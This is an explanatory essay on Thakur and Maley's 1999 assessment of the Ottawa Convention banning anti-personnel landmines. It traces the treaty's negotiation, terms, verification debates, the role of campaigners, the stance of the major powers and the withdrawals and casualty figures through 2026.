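# Thakur and Maley's 1999 assessment of the Ottawa landmine treaty

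## The 1999 article and the treaty it assesses

In 1999 Ramesh Thakur and William Maley published *The Ottawa Convention on Landmines: A Landmark Humanitarian Treaty in Arms Control?* in the journal *Global Governance* (volume 5, number 3, July–September, pages 273–302). The article is about the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty banning the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which are set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Governments negotiated the treaty in little more than a year, outside the United Nations' usual forums, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. The United States, Russia, China and India (the "major powers" from here on) have never joined.

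Both authors had worked on mines before. Maley edited *Dealing with Mines*, a 1994 collection for peacekeepers and aid agencies that the Australian Defence Force Academy published in Canberra. Thakur wrote a short piece on anti-personnel mines for the journal *Pacifica Review* in 1998. He later became a UN Assistant Secretary-General, and then a professor at the Australian National University and editor-in-chief of *Global Governance*, according to the biographical note to Thakur (2017), which discusses the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

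This account draws on the 1999 article's catalogue record, its short abstract and later works that cite it, not on its text. The abstract of *The Ottawa Convention on Landmines* (1999) lists arms control, international humanitarian law and the problem of landmines as topics but gives no conclusion. Thakur reused some of the material in *Global norms and international humanitarian law* (2001), where a note identifies one subsection as an adaptation of pages 275 to 277. Garcia (2015), in *Humanitarian security regimes*, cites the article in a footnote on the arms control literature but does not discuss its argument. Hayashi (2006), in *The Ottawa Convention on Landmines in Two Perspectives*, reports and disputes a position that Thakur and Maley took on how to hold states to the treaty.

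### Three claims in one title

The title's question combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. Calling the treaty a landmark means claiming that it was new or that it changed what came after. Its novelty was easy to judge in 1999. As Hayashi shows, earlier law limited how armies could use mines but left production and possession almost untouched. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, an analysis from the autumn of 1997, called the negotiations unprecedented in arms control history. The treaty's lasting influence was harder to judge because it was only months old.

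International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including which weapons armies may use and how. Humanitarian disarmament is a newer term for banning or limiting weapons mainly to prevent human suffering. Garcia credits the mine treaty with starting it. She also includes action on cluster munitions, and says it could later extend to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

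Arms control limits the weapons that states may have, make or transfer, and states have traditionally agreed to it for their own security. An arms control treaty normally depends on reciprocity, because no government will keep scrapping its weapons while a rival secretly builds them up. A serious breach by one party can therefore release the others. Humanitarian law, by contrast, binds an army even when its enemy breaks the rules. Hayashi calls the Ottawa Convention a "hybrid" because it contains both kinds of duty, a ban on use and limits on possession, production and transfer. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also combines them, but its negotiators were mainly concerned with hidden production and stocks, whereas the mine treaty responded to a weapon that soldiers and rebels were using every day.

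### Anti-personnel mines and the 1996 protocol

Armies lay anti-personnel mines to stop the enemy from clearing anti-tank minefields, to keep infantry off airfields and to guard their own positions against surprise attack. The mines stay live after the soldiers leave. According to the treaty's preamble, they were killing or maiming hundreds of people every week, mostly civilians, and were holding up reconstruction and the return of refugees years after the fighting. Clearance was very slow. The Arms Control Association reported in 1997 that as many as 3 million mines might remain in Mozambique and that deminers had removed only 30,000 in the previous five years, a rate at which clearing 3 million would take 500 years.

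Until 1997 the main treaty rules on mines came from the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can defeat a proposal. The original mine protocol banned armies from directing mines at civilians or using them indiscriminately, but allowed their use against military targets. A conference to strengthen the protocol opened in Vienna in the autumn of 1995 and broke up without agreement. It adopted an amended text in Geneva on 3 May 1996.

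The amended protocol tightened the rules by requiring anti-personnel mines to be detectable. Armies could still use long-lived mines if they marked, fenced and monitored the minefield, and short-lived "smart" mines if these destroyed or deactivated themselves. The protocol also set some limits on transfers and added duties to clear mines once hostilities ended.

Supporters of a ban found the amended protocol far too weak. A technical annex gave states nine years' grace for older mines that were hard to detect or could not deactivate themselves, and in the meantime asked them only to minimise the use of these mines "to the extent feasible". Hayashi notes that fencing and monitoring a minefield is often unrealistic in war, and the protocol had no procedure for checking whether anyone did it. Some lawyers suspected that its approval of smart mines would encourage armies to develop more of them.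 More than 40 states already wanted to prohibit anti-personnel mines outright. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe "widespread dismay" as the conference closed. Both worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the ban and sent them to the final negotiations, so they were hardly neutral. But they also record that many of the changes were welcome, and that most observers thought the amended protocol was the strictest agreement possible at the time.

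### From Canada's invitation to entry into force

The negotiations that proved those observers wrong are known as the Ottawa process. As the Geneva conference ended, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of states that favoured a ban. The meeting took place in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. In the closing session the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The invitation surprised the delegations, and only about 50 governments had publicly backed a comprehensive ban by then. The invitation received immediate support from the ICRC's president, the UN Secretary-General and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 1992.

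Austria circulated a first draft of the treaty within weeks. On 10 December 1996 the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge states to conclude a ban treaty as soon as possible. The vote did not commit states to Canada's timetable, and many governments that voted in favour never signed the treaty.

The drafting took most of 1997, and Maslen and Herby trace it from meeting to meeting. Representatives of 111 governments discussed the Austrian text in Vienna from 12 to 14 February, and Austria issued a second draft on 14 March. On 24 and 25 April, 121 countries attended a meeting Germany hosted in Bonn on how to verify that states comply. In Brussels, from 24 to 27 June, 97 of the 156 states present signed a declaration forwarding a third draft for final negotiation. Unlike the eventual treaty, the declaration left out help for mine victims, and it covered the destruction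 of mines already cleared but included no absolute duty to clear the rest.

The final conference opened in Oslo on 1 September, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The participants accepted a text on 18 September, ahead of schedule, and governments signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. Maslen and Herby count 121 governments at the ceremony, while the usual total for December is 122 signatures. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius also ratified the treaty at the ceremony.

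The treaty was to enter into force on the first day of the sixth month after the month of its fortieth ratification. The fortieth ratification came in September 1998, so the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. According to Garcia, the fifteen months from signature to entry into force was the shortest interval for any international agreement at the time.

### What the treaty requires

Each party to the treaty undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. This rules out retaliation in kind and covers civil wars, where mines were doing much of the harm. The same undertaking covers developing, producing, acquiring, keeping and transferring the mines, and helping anyone else do any of these things. But a party may keep the minimum number of mines it needs to train deminers and develop clearance methods, and may transfer mines for destruction. No state may attach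 reservations to the treaty.

Most of the remaining duties have deadlines, which run separately for each state from the day the treaty enters into force for it.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Destroy stockpiled mines | Four years |
| Destroy all mines in the ground | Ten years, with renewable extensions of up to ten years each if a majority of voting parties agree |
| Mark, monitor and fence mined areas until clearance | As soon as possible |
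| Report to the UN Secretary-General on stocks, mined areas and destruction | Within 180 days, then every year |
| Help to care for mine victims and reintegrate them | None; the duty falls on each state "in a position to do so" |

The first Austrian draft had allowed one year to destroy stockpiles and five to clear mines. The negotiators relaxed this timetable but refused exceptions to the ban on use, including a limited one for national security emergencies that one government proposed in Oslo. Victim assistance is the treaty's weakest provision. The Arms Control Association called the formula for funding it and demining "deliberately vague".

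The definition of an anti-personnel mine was also important. The amended CCW protocol covered mines "primarily" designed to explode on contact with a person, which let governments argue that a mine with another main purpose fell outside the rules. The ICRC and the ICBL pressed for the word's removal, and Austria's second draft dropped it. The treaty instead exempts anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tampers with it. Several delegations insisted that the exemption did not cover devices so sensitive that an innocent touch would trigger them. The treaty text refers to attempts to tamper with or "otherwise intentionally disturb" the mine. According to Maslen and Herby, improvised bombs count as anti-personnel mines if they work like them.

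The first states bound by the treaty had until March 2003 to destroy their stockpiles and until March 2009 to clear their mined areas. Their first reports were not due until late August 1999. Thakur and Maley published their assessment in the July–September 1999 issue, so they could examine the treaty's text, the negotiations and states' early behaviour, but had almost no record of performance to assess.

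### How to hold states to it

Governments had split over verification at the Vienna and Bonn meetings. Germany proposed inspections on request, and the ICBL's 1996 draft included a verification annex. The ICRC favoured verification where possible but urged states not to let the issue delay the ban. It argued that earlier bans on particular weapons had worked tolerably well without inspectors.

The outcome was a compromise. A party that suspects another of cheating sends a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the accused state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to the next annual meeting of the parties, or to a special meeting if a third of them agree. The meeting can decide, by majority vote if necessary, to send up to nine experts to investigate, and it may then suggest remedies. Hayashi points out that the 28 days for a reply,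 plus up to 28 more before a special meeting, give the accused state ample time to empty a depot. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can demand a challenge inspection without first asking for clarification, and the parties can take grave cases to the UN Security Council. The mine treaty makes no provision for a state that ignores the suggested remedies.

According to Hayashi, Thakur and Maley argued that relying heavily on inspections misunderstands the treaty, which belongs primarily to humanitarian law. They looked instead to continued stigma, with non-governmental organisations as "compliance watchdogs", and held that "fear of disapprobation" is the strongest force behind humanitarian law in general. Hayashi's account shows that they classified the treaty primarily as humanitarian law, at least for purposes of enforcement, but does not show whether they considered it a landmark.

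Hayashi accepts that stigma has force, but she does not think the label "humanitarian law" is a reason to leave arms control tools aside. In her view, a treaty that also limits possession and production can borrow them. Yet some of her own evidence favours Thakur and Maley. Arms control treaties usually let a state leave when it judges its supreme interests to be in danger. Under the Ottawa Convention, withdrawal takes six months, and a state at war when that period ends stays bound until the war is over. Clauses of this sort come from the Geneva Conventions, and Hayashi takes this one as a sign that the treaty is first of all humanitarian law. Five European states have since left under it. She also finds it hard to see why a party that re-equipped its forces with mines would radically change the position of the others. If she is right, the classic security argument for inspections, that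 no state dares disarm while a rival may be cheating, is weak for landmines.

There is still a humanitarian argument for inspections, but its strength depends on the type of breach. Mines in the ground injure people, and campaigners can publicise the injuries that doctors, deminers and reporters document. Mines in a closed military store have hurt nobody yet and are hard for outsiders to find, and stigma can do little about a stockpile that no one knows exists. When Hayashi wrote, governments were still divided over whether fact-finding missions should become a regular tool or remain a last resort.

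## What was new about the Ottawa process

People who call the Ottawa Convention a landmark usually have the negotiations in mind. There is some truth in each of their claims, but several describe things that had happened before. They say that states had to endorse a ban before they could vote on its terms, and that a two-thirds majority could settle a dispute if consensus failed. They also say that campaigners persuaded many governments to treat mines as a humanitarian problem instead of a military one, then helped to draft the text, and that the whole process took only about 14 months.

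### Who could vote

At the Oslo conference of September 1997, only governments that had formally supported the Brussels Declaration counted as participants and could vote. The declaration endorsed a comprehensive ban and the goal of signing it by December. Maslen and Herby note that every other government present was an observer, like the Red Cross and the ICBL. Opponents of the ban could therefore attend and argue, but not vote. Short (1998) argues in *A New Model for Arms Control?* that the most reluctant government usually sets the terms in disarmament talks, and that this self-selection prevented that in the Ottawa process.

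The United States and Britain qualified as full participants at the first Ottawa meeting in October 1996, although both still wanted to keep anti-personnel mines. But a government that had signed the declaration could hardly reopen the question of whether to ban the mines at all.

The voting rule was much less original. Norway, the host, modelled it on the rules used to negotiate the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, and Maslen and Herby welcome it as a return to the traditional way of making humanitarian law. Consensus was the newer practice. Rutherford (1999) writes in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* that it became standard during the Cold War so that negotiators would not leave out a large bloc of states. The delegates at Oslo never took a vote. Rutherford thinks the threat of one was enough, because a government that wanted to weaken the ban had to know it could win over a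 large number of delegations. If all 97 signatories of the declaration had voted, that government would have needed 65 votes.

### The American proposals at Oslo

The United States paid little attention to the process until the text was nearly finished. It then presented five demands in Oslo as a single package. Rutherford lists an exception for Korea, a later date for the treaty to take effect, a different definition of an anti-personnel mine, stronger verification, and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. Holly Burkhalter, who coordinated the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, omits verification from her list in an Institute for Policy Studies briefing and includes a right to sign with reservations. Maslen and Herby, who were present, record a further proposal about foreign-owned mines.

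Two of the demands mattered most to the Pentagon. It wanted to be able to scatter mines in the path of a North Korean advance and to keep its "mixed systems", canisters of anti-tank mines that also hold anti-personnel mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines.

| Change sought | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Exception for activities in support of the UN command in Korea | Delegates refused it after long discussion |
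| Exemption for anti-personnel mines in mixed systems | Delegates refused it |
| Delay in applying the treaty, of up to nine years in Burkhalter's account | Delegates considered a general transition period, then dropped it because it would not have secured early American membership |
| Right to leave in an emergency | The treaty allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but a state at war stays bound |
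| Right to sign with reservations | The treaty allows none |
| Exemption for foreign-owned mines on a member's territory | Delegates refused it |

The conference settled for the fact-finding missions described earlier as its means of verification. It did accept amendments from other governments, including Britain's wording on anti-handling devices and an Australian initiative on improvised mines. American officials complained that their allies had won an exemption for the devices that protected their anti-tank mines, while the United States had won none for the small anti-personnel mines it used for the same purpose. Burkhalter replies that the treaty permits only devices that react to deliberate tampering. But she concedes that in 2000 its members had still not agreed which devices met that test, so the complaint had some substance.

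Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked any text that lacked the Korean exception on its own. The other governments would then have had to grant the exception, abandon the treaty or start again elsewhere. Supporters of a total ban could have blocked the exception too, but deadlock would have hurt them far more than it hurt the Americans, because existing law already allowed armies to use mines. Docherty (2013), in *Ending Civilian Suffering*, describes a similar case in Geneva in 1996, when the major military powers used the CCW's consensus requirement to block a complete ban.

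Granting the geographic exception would probably have led to others, and Hayashi reports that the negotiators were convinced it might. Patrick Leahy, the American senator who led the campaign for a ban in Congress, argued that a treaty based on stigma "cannot have different standards for different nations". The refusal meant losing the American signature, since Washington had said it would sign if it got its exceptions. It is hard to tell how much the voting rule affected the outcome. The voting states had already endorsed a comprehensive ban, and they might have turned down the American package under any rule short of unanimity.

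### The precedent of 1899

Rutherford argues in his 1999 article that the process was less novel than its admirers thought. He compares it with the first Hague Peace Conference, which met from 18 May to 29 July 1899 at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II. The conference adopted declarations against dum-dum (expanding) bullets, projectiles that spread poison gas, and explosives dropped from balloons. Rutherford finds eight similarities with Ottawa. Both sets of talks were called by an individual political leader, used majority voting, moved fast, and produced little verification. Both also had broad aims of peace, simple prohibitions and strong public support, and went ahead against the wishes of major powers.

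One episode at The Hague closely resembles the argument over Korea. Britain wanted an exception allowing expanding bullets against people its delegate called "savages", who he said kept advancing after ordinary bullets had hit them. Another delegate answered that soldiers would then have to carry two cartridge belts, in case they met a European army. The majority refused the exception, and Britain did not sign.

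The comparison is weaker on opposition from major powers. According to Rutherford's own figures, between 89 and 96 per cent of the participating states signed each of the three declarations, and he names only Britain and the United States as opponents. Germany objected at first but signed all three. The Ottawa treaty faces a much larger problem because the United States, Russia, China and India have all stayed out of it.

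The speed of the Ottawa process was also less remarkable than it sounds. Governments had concluded the Biological Weapons Convention less than three years after the United States renounced those weapons in 1969, although the 1980 CCW took 73 months to negotiate by Rutherford's count, and formal talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention ran from 1984 to 1993. The Ottawa negotiators also started with a good deal of finished text. Austria's first draft drew on the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the definition of "transfer" came almost word for word from the CCW's mine protocol. But Axworthy's deadline did force governments that had spoken vaguely of an eventual ban to choose, and Rutherford credits it with helping Italian campaigners bring in Italy, then one of the world's leading mine producers.

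The requirement that states endorse a ban before voting on it is the procedural feature most likely to be new, since none of the eight parallels concerns it.

### How campaigners changed the subject

Six organisations launched the ICBL, including Human Rights Watch, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the German medical charity Medico International. By the end of the 1990s it had more than 1,400 member groups in some 90 countries. According to Rutherford's *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000), campaigners put mine survivors at the centre of their reports and conferences, and circulated a list of "good guy" governments to the press, which embarrassed those left off it. They also recruited soldiers. In April 1996 the Vietnam veterans' group paid for a full-page letter in the *New York Times* in which fifteen retired military leaders supported a ban, including Norman Schwarzkopf,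 the American commander in the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa's defence minister later told Rutherford that Schwarzkopf's support had greatly influenced his own government.

The campaign also relied on alarming numbers, many of them wrong. The estimate for Afghanistan was at first 35 million mines and later 10 million, but even the lower figure would have required Soviet troops to lay about 3,000 a day for nine years. The first estimate of Iraqi mines in the Gulf War was 9 million, but a later survey found about 1.7 million. Rutherford is credible on this because he sympathised with the campaign and had testified at a US Senate hearing on mines in 1994. He says that hardly anyone seriously challenged the figures until the months before the signing, too late to distract attention from the issue. But the casualties were real, and even the ban's critics accepted that mines were causing a humanitarian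 problem.

Campaigners based their legal argument on proportionality, the rule in humanitarian law against attacks that harm civilians out of proportion to their military value. They argued that a commander who lays a mine cannot judge this, because the mine may explode years later. Robert Sherman of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected that shells and bombs also kill children and soldiers alike, but he admitted that mines go on killing for longer after a war.

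The ICBL argued that mines were not useful enough to justify the harm they caused, without denying that they were useful in some situations. Canadian and other pro-ban diplomats copied this approach because a long debate about battlefield value would have strengthened the case for moving the talks to the CCW or the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing negotiating body, both of which decide by consensus. The humanitarian argument therefore also helped protect the Ottawa process's voting rules, which did not require consensus.

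The mine treaty is mainly meant to protect civilians, whereas most of the early weapons bans were meant to spare wounded soldiers. Humanitarian objections to weapons were not new. Docherty traces them to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding projectiles, and the Red Cross had argued against mines in the 1970s.

Campaigners had no vote on the treaty, but they helped to draft it in the sense that they supplied clauses and arguments for governments to accept or reject. The ICBL proposed the clause on the social and economic reintegration of survivors. When Italy suggested at Oslo that it might keep as many as 200,000 mines for training, the ICBL got a figure of 1,500 to 2,000 read into the record as the meaning of the "minimum number" the treaty allowed states to keep. It failed to get an explicit statement that the treaty binds rebels as well as governments, or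 to stop the exemption for anti-handling devices.

### Doubts about civil society's role

Short, writing three months after the signing, accepted that the ban itself was stronger than any earlier rule on mines. But she found the treaty weak in areas that campaigners had traditionally cared about most. It defines a mine by its design rather than by how it functions, and it does not define "vehicle". The ban covers a Claymore, a mine that fires fragments in one direction, only when it is fitted with a tripwire, which soldiers can easily add in the field. Only governments can ask for an investigation of suspected cheating, and the promises of money for clearance are tentative.

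She blames the partnership between campaigners and governments for some of this. The first meetings of the core group of states left out the ICBL, which suggests to her that the political will might have existed without the ICBL. The definition changed with no discussion among the campaigning organisations. She argues that if they had been outside the process, they would have acted as watchdogs and protested loudly. This last argument is not very convincing, because campaigners did act as watchdogs at the CCW, where they were shut out of the negotiations, and that conference produced a weaker definition than Ottawa did. The exemption for anti-handling devices also had strong government support, since it copied a statement that Germany and more than 20 other delegations had made in Geneva.

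Beier and Crosby (1998), in *Harnessing change for continuity*, raise a broader doubt by asking whether civil society changed how states understand security or served as a "conduit" through which military, political and economic forces found new ways to pursue old interests. They ask this about each of the treaty's main parts, which are the bans on use and production and the duties to clear mines and help victims. Judging by their title, they lean towards the second answer. Short gives an example of the kind of interest they may have in mind, reporting that aid groups at Oslo feared clearance money would go to high-tech research in rich countries, little of which had worked in the field.

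State interests could also explain which states signed. Rutherford's 2000 article reports that, in March 1999, 12 of 17 states in the Middle East and North Africa were outside the treaty, compared with 2 of 35 in the Americas. States with dangerous neighbours mostly kept their mines. Rutherford replies that interests can explain who signed but not why governments came to consider a ban. Soviet forces mined Afghanistan heavily in the 1980s, and Cambodia was also heavily mined that decade, but neither case led to any international move towards a ban. Eight of the twelve largest producers and exporters of the previous thirty years also signed, so the members included states with something to give up. But he concedes that his claim that states signed because of the campaigners' work is "hypothetical".

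Hynek, in *Humanitarian Arms Control, Symbiotic Functionalism and the Concept of Middlepowerhood*, gives more weight to a change inside governments. Canada's Liberal Party won power in 1993 after promising to open foreign policy to outside groups and define security more broadly. The Canadian campaign began attending government meetings in 1995 and later joined the national delegation. It taught officials to see mines as a humanitarian problem, but only because ministers had let it in. Axworthy, not the campaign, took the negotiations outside the UN. Hynek lists the 1999 *Global Governance* article, under Thakur's name alone, among six works that treat the ban as a victory of civil society over states. He applies this sweeping label in a citation without discussion, so readers can learn little from it about what Thakur and Maley argued.

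Hynek and Rutherford both say that campaigners made mines a humanitarian issue, so they disagree less than they appear to. But the evidence favours Hynek's account of Canada's decision to leave the consensus forums, because campaigners had wanted a ban for years and could not convene a treaty conference themselves.

### Two kinds of law in one treaty

The treaties of 1899 and 1997 differ most in their contents, which Rutherford deliberately leaves aside. The Hague declarations restricted the use of weapons but did not require anyone to destroy a stockpile or close a factory.

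Hayashi explains that the humanitarian half of the Ottawa Convention makes the ban on using mines absolute. She argues that it also bars members from suspending the treaty when one of them breaks it, as they could with an ordinary disarmament treaty, because the law of treaties protects humanitarian provisions from suspension. The disarmament half cuts off supply by destroying stocks and ending production, which makes the promise not to use mines much harder to break. Under the earlier rules, an army that promised to use mines lawfully could still have millions within reach.

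No earlier treaty had joined the two kinds of rule for a conventional weapon. Docherty, who works for Human Rights Watch and took part in the later negotiations on cluster munitions, adds that the treaty's purpose was also new. She classes the chemical treaty as "security disarmament", written mainly to protect states from one another, and the CCW as "hybrid", because it balances military and humanitarian aims. Hayashi uses "hybrid" in a different sense. The mine treaty is Docherty's first case of humanitarian disarmament. Its preamble opens with the people mines kill and maim and, unlike the preambles of the other two, never mentions the UN Charter. The treaty also adds remedies for past harm, and its concern for victims has no precedent in the earlier treaties she examines.

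Combining disarmament law with the law on conduct in war creates some awkward cases. Disarmament treaties commonly forbid members to help anyone else do what the treaty bans. Under the Ottawa Convention, this covers licensing a foreign factory to make mines, for example. Because the convention also governs conduct in war, the same clause affects soldiers who fight beside an ally that still uses mines. To address this, Canada declared when it ratified the convention that its troops would not break the treaty merely by taking part in a UN operation in which a non-member used mines.

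## What a ban can do without the major powers

The governments at Oslo chose a ban without exceptions over an American signature. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues for this kind of choice on the grounds that a strict treaty can restrain even the governments that refuse to join it, and may therefore do more good than a weak treaty that everyone accepts. The book examines the mine ban alongside the International Criminal Court, which the United States, Russia and China also stayed out of.

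The argument depends on a clear rule. Under the amended CCW protocol, a government accused of misusing mines could reply that it had fenced the minefield, or that the mines would soon destroy themselves. A total ban rules out these defences, so critics can condemn any newly laid anti-personnel mine by a standard that most governments accept. Countries outside the treaty also face practical difficulties, because it forbids members to help them use mines or to supply them. These countries have no legal duty to stop using mines, but they may decide that the weapon is not worth the trouble. Those that depend on treaty members as allies or trading partners have the most reason to give it up.

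### How outsiders have behaved

The United States has the most open record of any country outside the treaty, and some of the evidence for the treaty's influence comes from opponents of the ban. In *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Groves and Bromund (2010) argue that the United States should never join. They report that American aircraft dropped about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, some of them anti-vehicle. For the years since, they cite only reports that American troops used anti-personnel mines in Afghanistan. The United States has not exported anti-personnel mines since 1992. In 2004 the Bush administration, which also rejected the treaty, decided to give up all mines without a self-destruct mechanism after 2010. The Pentagon hired two companies to develop anti-personnel weapons that would comply with the treaty.

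The treaty cannot explain all of these US actions. The export ban came five years before the signing, and the 2004 policy followed the CCW's approach of favouring short-lived mines, although it went further than the protocol required. The contracts for compliant weapons are better evidence of the treaty's influence, since the United States had no legal duty to comply with a treaty it had refused to sign.

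American restraint has also proved easy to reverse. The Obama administration limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, and the first Trump administration lifted the limit in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022 but approved supplying mines to Ukraine in November 2024. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, revoked Biden's policy. If the stigma influenced American policy, it did so only under presidents willing to accept it.

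The United States has paid for much of the work that the treaty requires of other countries. According to Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), it was the largest donor to mine action in 2024, even after cutting its contribution by more than a third. In 2025 it froze funding across the sector, which left clearance programmes short of money (UN News, 2025).

Few of the other countries outside the treaty have recently used mines. *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), from the ICBL's research project, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, counted 31 countries outside the treaty and reported extensive use by Myanmar and Russia. UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) adds Iran and North Korea. Supporters of the ban can fairly point out that this list is short, but most countries outside the treaty were not fighting a war in which they would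 have wanted mines. Russia, the only major power fighting a long land war, used them heavily.

### The military case against the ban

Groves and Bromund base their military argument on two studies from around the time the treaty entered into force, one by the US National Research Council and one by NATO's research organisation. Both found that anti-personnel mines gave armies advantages that no available alternative could match.

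In one of the computer simulations run at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, an isolated American platoon defended the edge of a wood against two enemy companies that outnumbered it by about seven to one. When the platoon had a minefield, the attackers lost 94 per cent of their force and never took the position. Without the minefield, they lost 25 per cent and took it every time.

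As Groves and Bromund describe it, the simulation compared a minefield with no minefield, so it gives little indication of how the platoon would have done with a substitute, such as a charge that a soldier sets off by remote control. The NATO study did consider such substitutes and found that they react more slowly, because someone has to see the enemy and decide to fire. They are also impractical replacements for mines scattered miles away, where no friendly soldier is watching.

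A 1996 study commissioned by the Red Cross likewise found that no single alternative did everything a mine does, and Groves and Bromund quote it for that finding. But the study also concluded that the historical record did not support claims that anti-personnel mines were indispensable. The two findings are compatible because a weapon can save a platoon without deciding a war. The simulation suggests that mines help most when a small force must hold off a much larger one.

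Groves and Bromund also argue that American mines cause little of the harm the treaty was written to stop. The Pentagon tested about 67,000 self-destructing mines and reported that 99.99 per cent destroyed themselves as designed. If a mine fails to do so, its battery runs down within 120 days and it can no longer explode. The National Research Council concluded that such mines "do not create a significant humanitarian hazard". This is a good argument against treating every mine alike. But the figures come from proving grounds, and even a short-lived mine can kill a farmer as easily as a soldier while it is active. An exemption for advanced mines would also have favoured rich armies and made the ban harder to defend to everyone else.

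### Objections to the process

Groves and Bromund think the states that possess a weapon should negotiate the rules for it. In their view, a ban among states that have already decided to give up the weapon "serves no purpose". They also say the process replaced elected governments with campaigners who answer to no voters. They add that it put pressure on responsible states while leaving the worst offenders alone.

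The record contradicts the claim that the treaty serves no purpose. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), citing Landmine Monitor 2026, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, which totalled more than 55 million mines. Some of these were probably old mines that armies would have scrapped anyway, but the members clearly had something to give up. Groves and Bromund listed Finland among four states that needed mines against dangerous neighbours, yet it joined two years later.

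Thakur and Maley's legal objection to the treaty's ban on reservations is also weak. They say that letting no state exempt itself from any provision intrudes on the US Senate's role in approving treaties. But the Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids reservations to its articles, and the United States ratified it in 1997.

Thakur and Maley's claim that some governments face more pressure than others is better supported. A campaign based on shame works best on governments that care about their reputation and allow a free press. Campaigners could do little to embarrass most of the governments that used mines in 2024 and 2025.

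### Whether better verification would have helped

Groves and Bromund call the treaty "an exercise in moral suasion" because it relies on members to report honestly on themselves and has only a slow procedure for investigating suspected breaches. They note that the ICBL describes its publication, the Monitor, as the treaty's "de facto monitoring regime", and object that governments should do the monitoring themselves.

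A private monitor can report on countries outside the treaty, such as Russia and Myanmar, which official inspectors would have had no right to enter. The difficulty of finding hidden stockpiles in member countries remains a real weakness.

The treaty's worst crisis came from members acting openly, not from secret cheating. Five European governments announced that they would leave and followed the legal procedure, and Ukraine publicly declared its suspension of the treaty. All six were responding to Russia, which had never joined. Stricter inspection of members would not have reassured them, because inspectors could not visit Russia.

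### The withdrawals and the rule for states at war

Any member may leave the Ottawa Convention by notifying the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council and fully explaining its reasons. Withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice, but a state that is at war at that point stays bound until the war ends.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 and left the Ottawa treaty that December. Finland followed in January 2026, and Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. The departing governments cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

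The treaty restricts withdrawal during war because a government is most tempted to use mines when it is already fighting. But the rule also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave early, since it may be unable to leave once the invasion begins. Ukraine's position would have shown this risk to the five governments that left, though they might have left even without the rule.

Ukraine is still a member. Because it is at war, withdrawal would not take effect until the fighting ended, so it has claimed to suspend the treaty during the war. Its foreign ministry says that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2014 and that their mass use since 2022 has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor calls the suspension unlawful. According to Global Rift, Canada and the UN also say the treaty does not allow it.

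The treaty's text strongly supports the critics. Members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", and a right to suspend the treaty in wartime would make the rule on withdrawal pointless. Ukraine also can't argue that Russia broke the treaty first, because Russia was never bound by it. Ukraine's complaint about fairness is much stronger than its legal case. The treaty requires it to fight without a weapon that its invader uses freely, and other members can offer it little in return except help clearing mines afterwards.

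The departure of five governments from the treaty is a problem for anyone who relies mainly on stigma, as Thakur and Maley did according to Hayashi. The five are democracies with close ties to other members, so they should have been especially sensitive to disapproval, yet they left even though they expected criticism. It seems that stigma can persuade a government to give up mines when it feels fairly safe, but that a serious threat of invasion can outweigh it.

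Most members have stayed in the treaty despite the withdrawals. It had 166 members in late 2025, after the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined. Five members then left and Lebanon joined, and *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group, puts the total at 162. The two Pacific states gave up little by joining. Lebanon's decision is more significant because the country has a recent history of war and borders Israel, which is outside the treaty.

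### What the casualty and clearance figures show

Landmine Monitor 2026 recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020 and about 10 per cent more than the 6,279 recorded for 2024 (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor 2025). About 84 per cent of the 2025 casualties were civilians.

The count covers much more than the weapons the treaty bans, including mines of all types, unexploded cluster munitions and other explosives left behind by war, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026). A child injured by an old shell is therefore included in the same total as a farmer injured by an anti-personnel mine. The total also depends on how well researchers can collect reports. The preliminary data from June 2026 listed 745 casualties in Myanmar, but the final figure in November was 1,891.

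Myanmar and Syria together account for half of the casualties, and neither has joined the treaty. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) describes a different problem in each country. In Myanmar, the army and the militias fighting it are both laying mines, and almost two-thirds of townships have some contamination. In Syria, casualties rose by more than 50 per cent to 1,602 as civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government. Many returned to land that was already dangerous, so the increase is poor evidence of new mine-laying.

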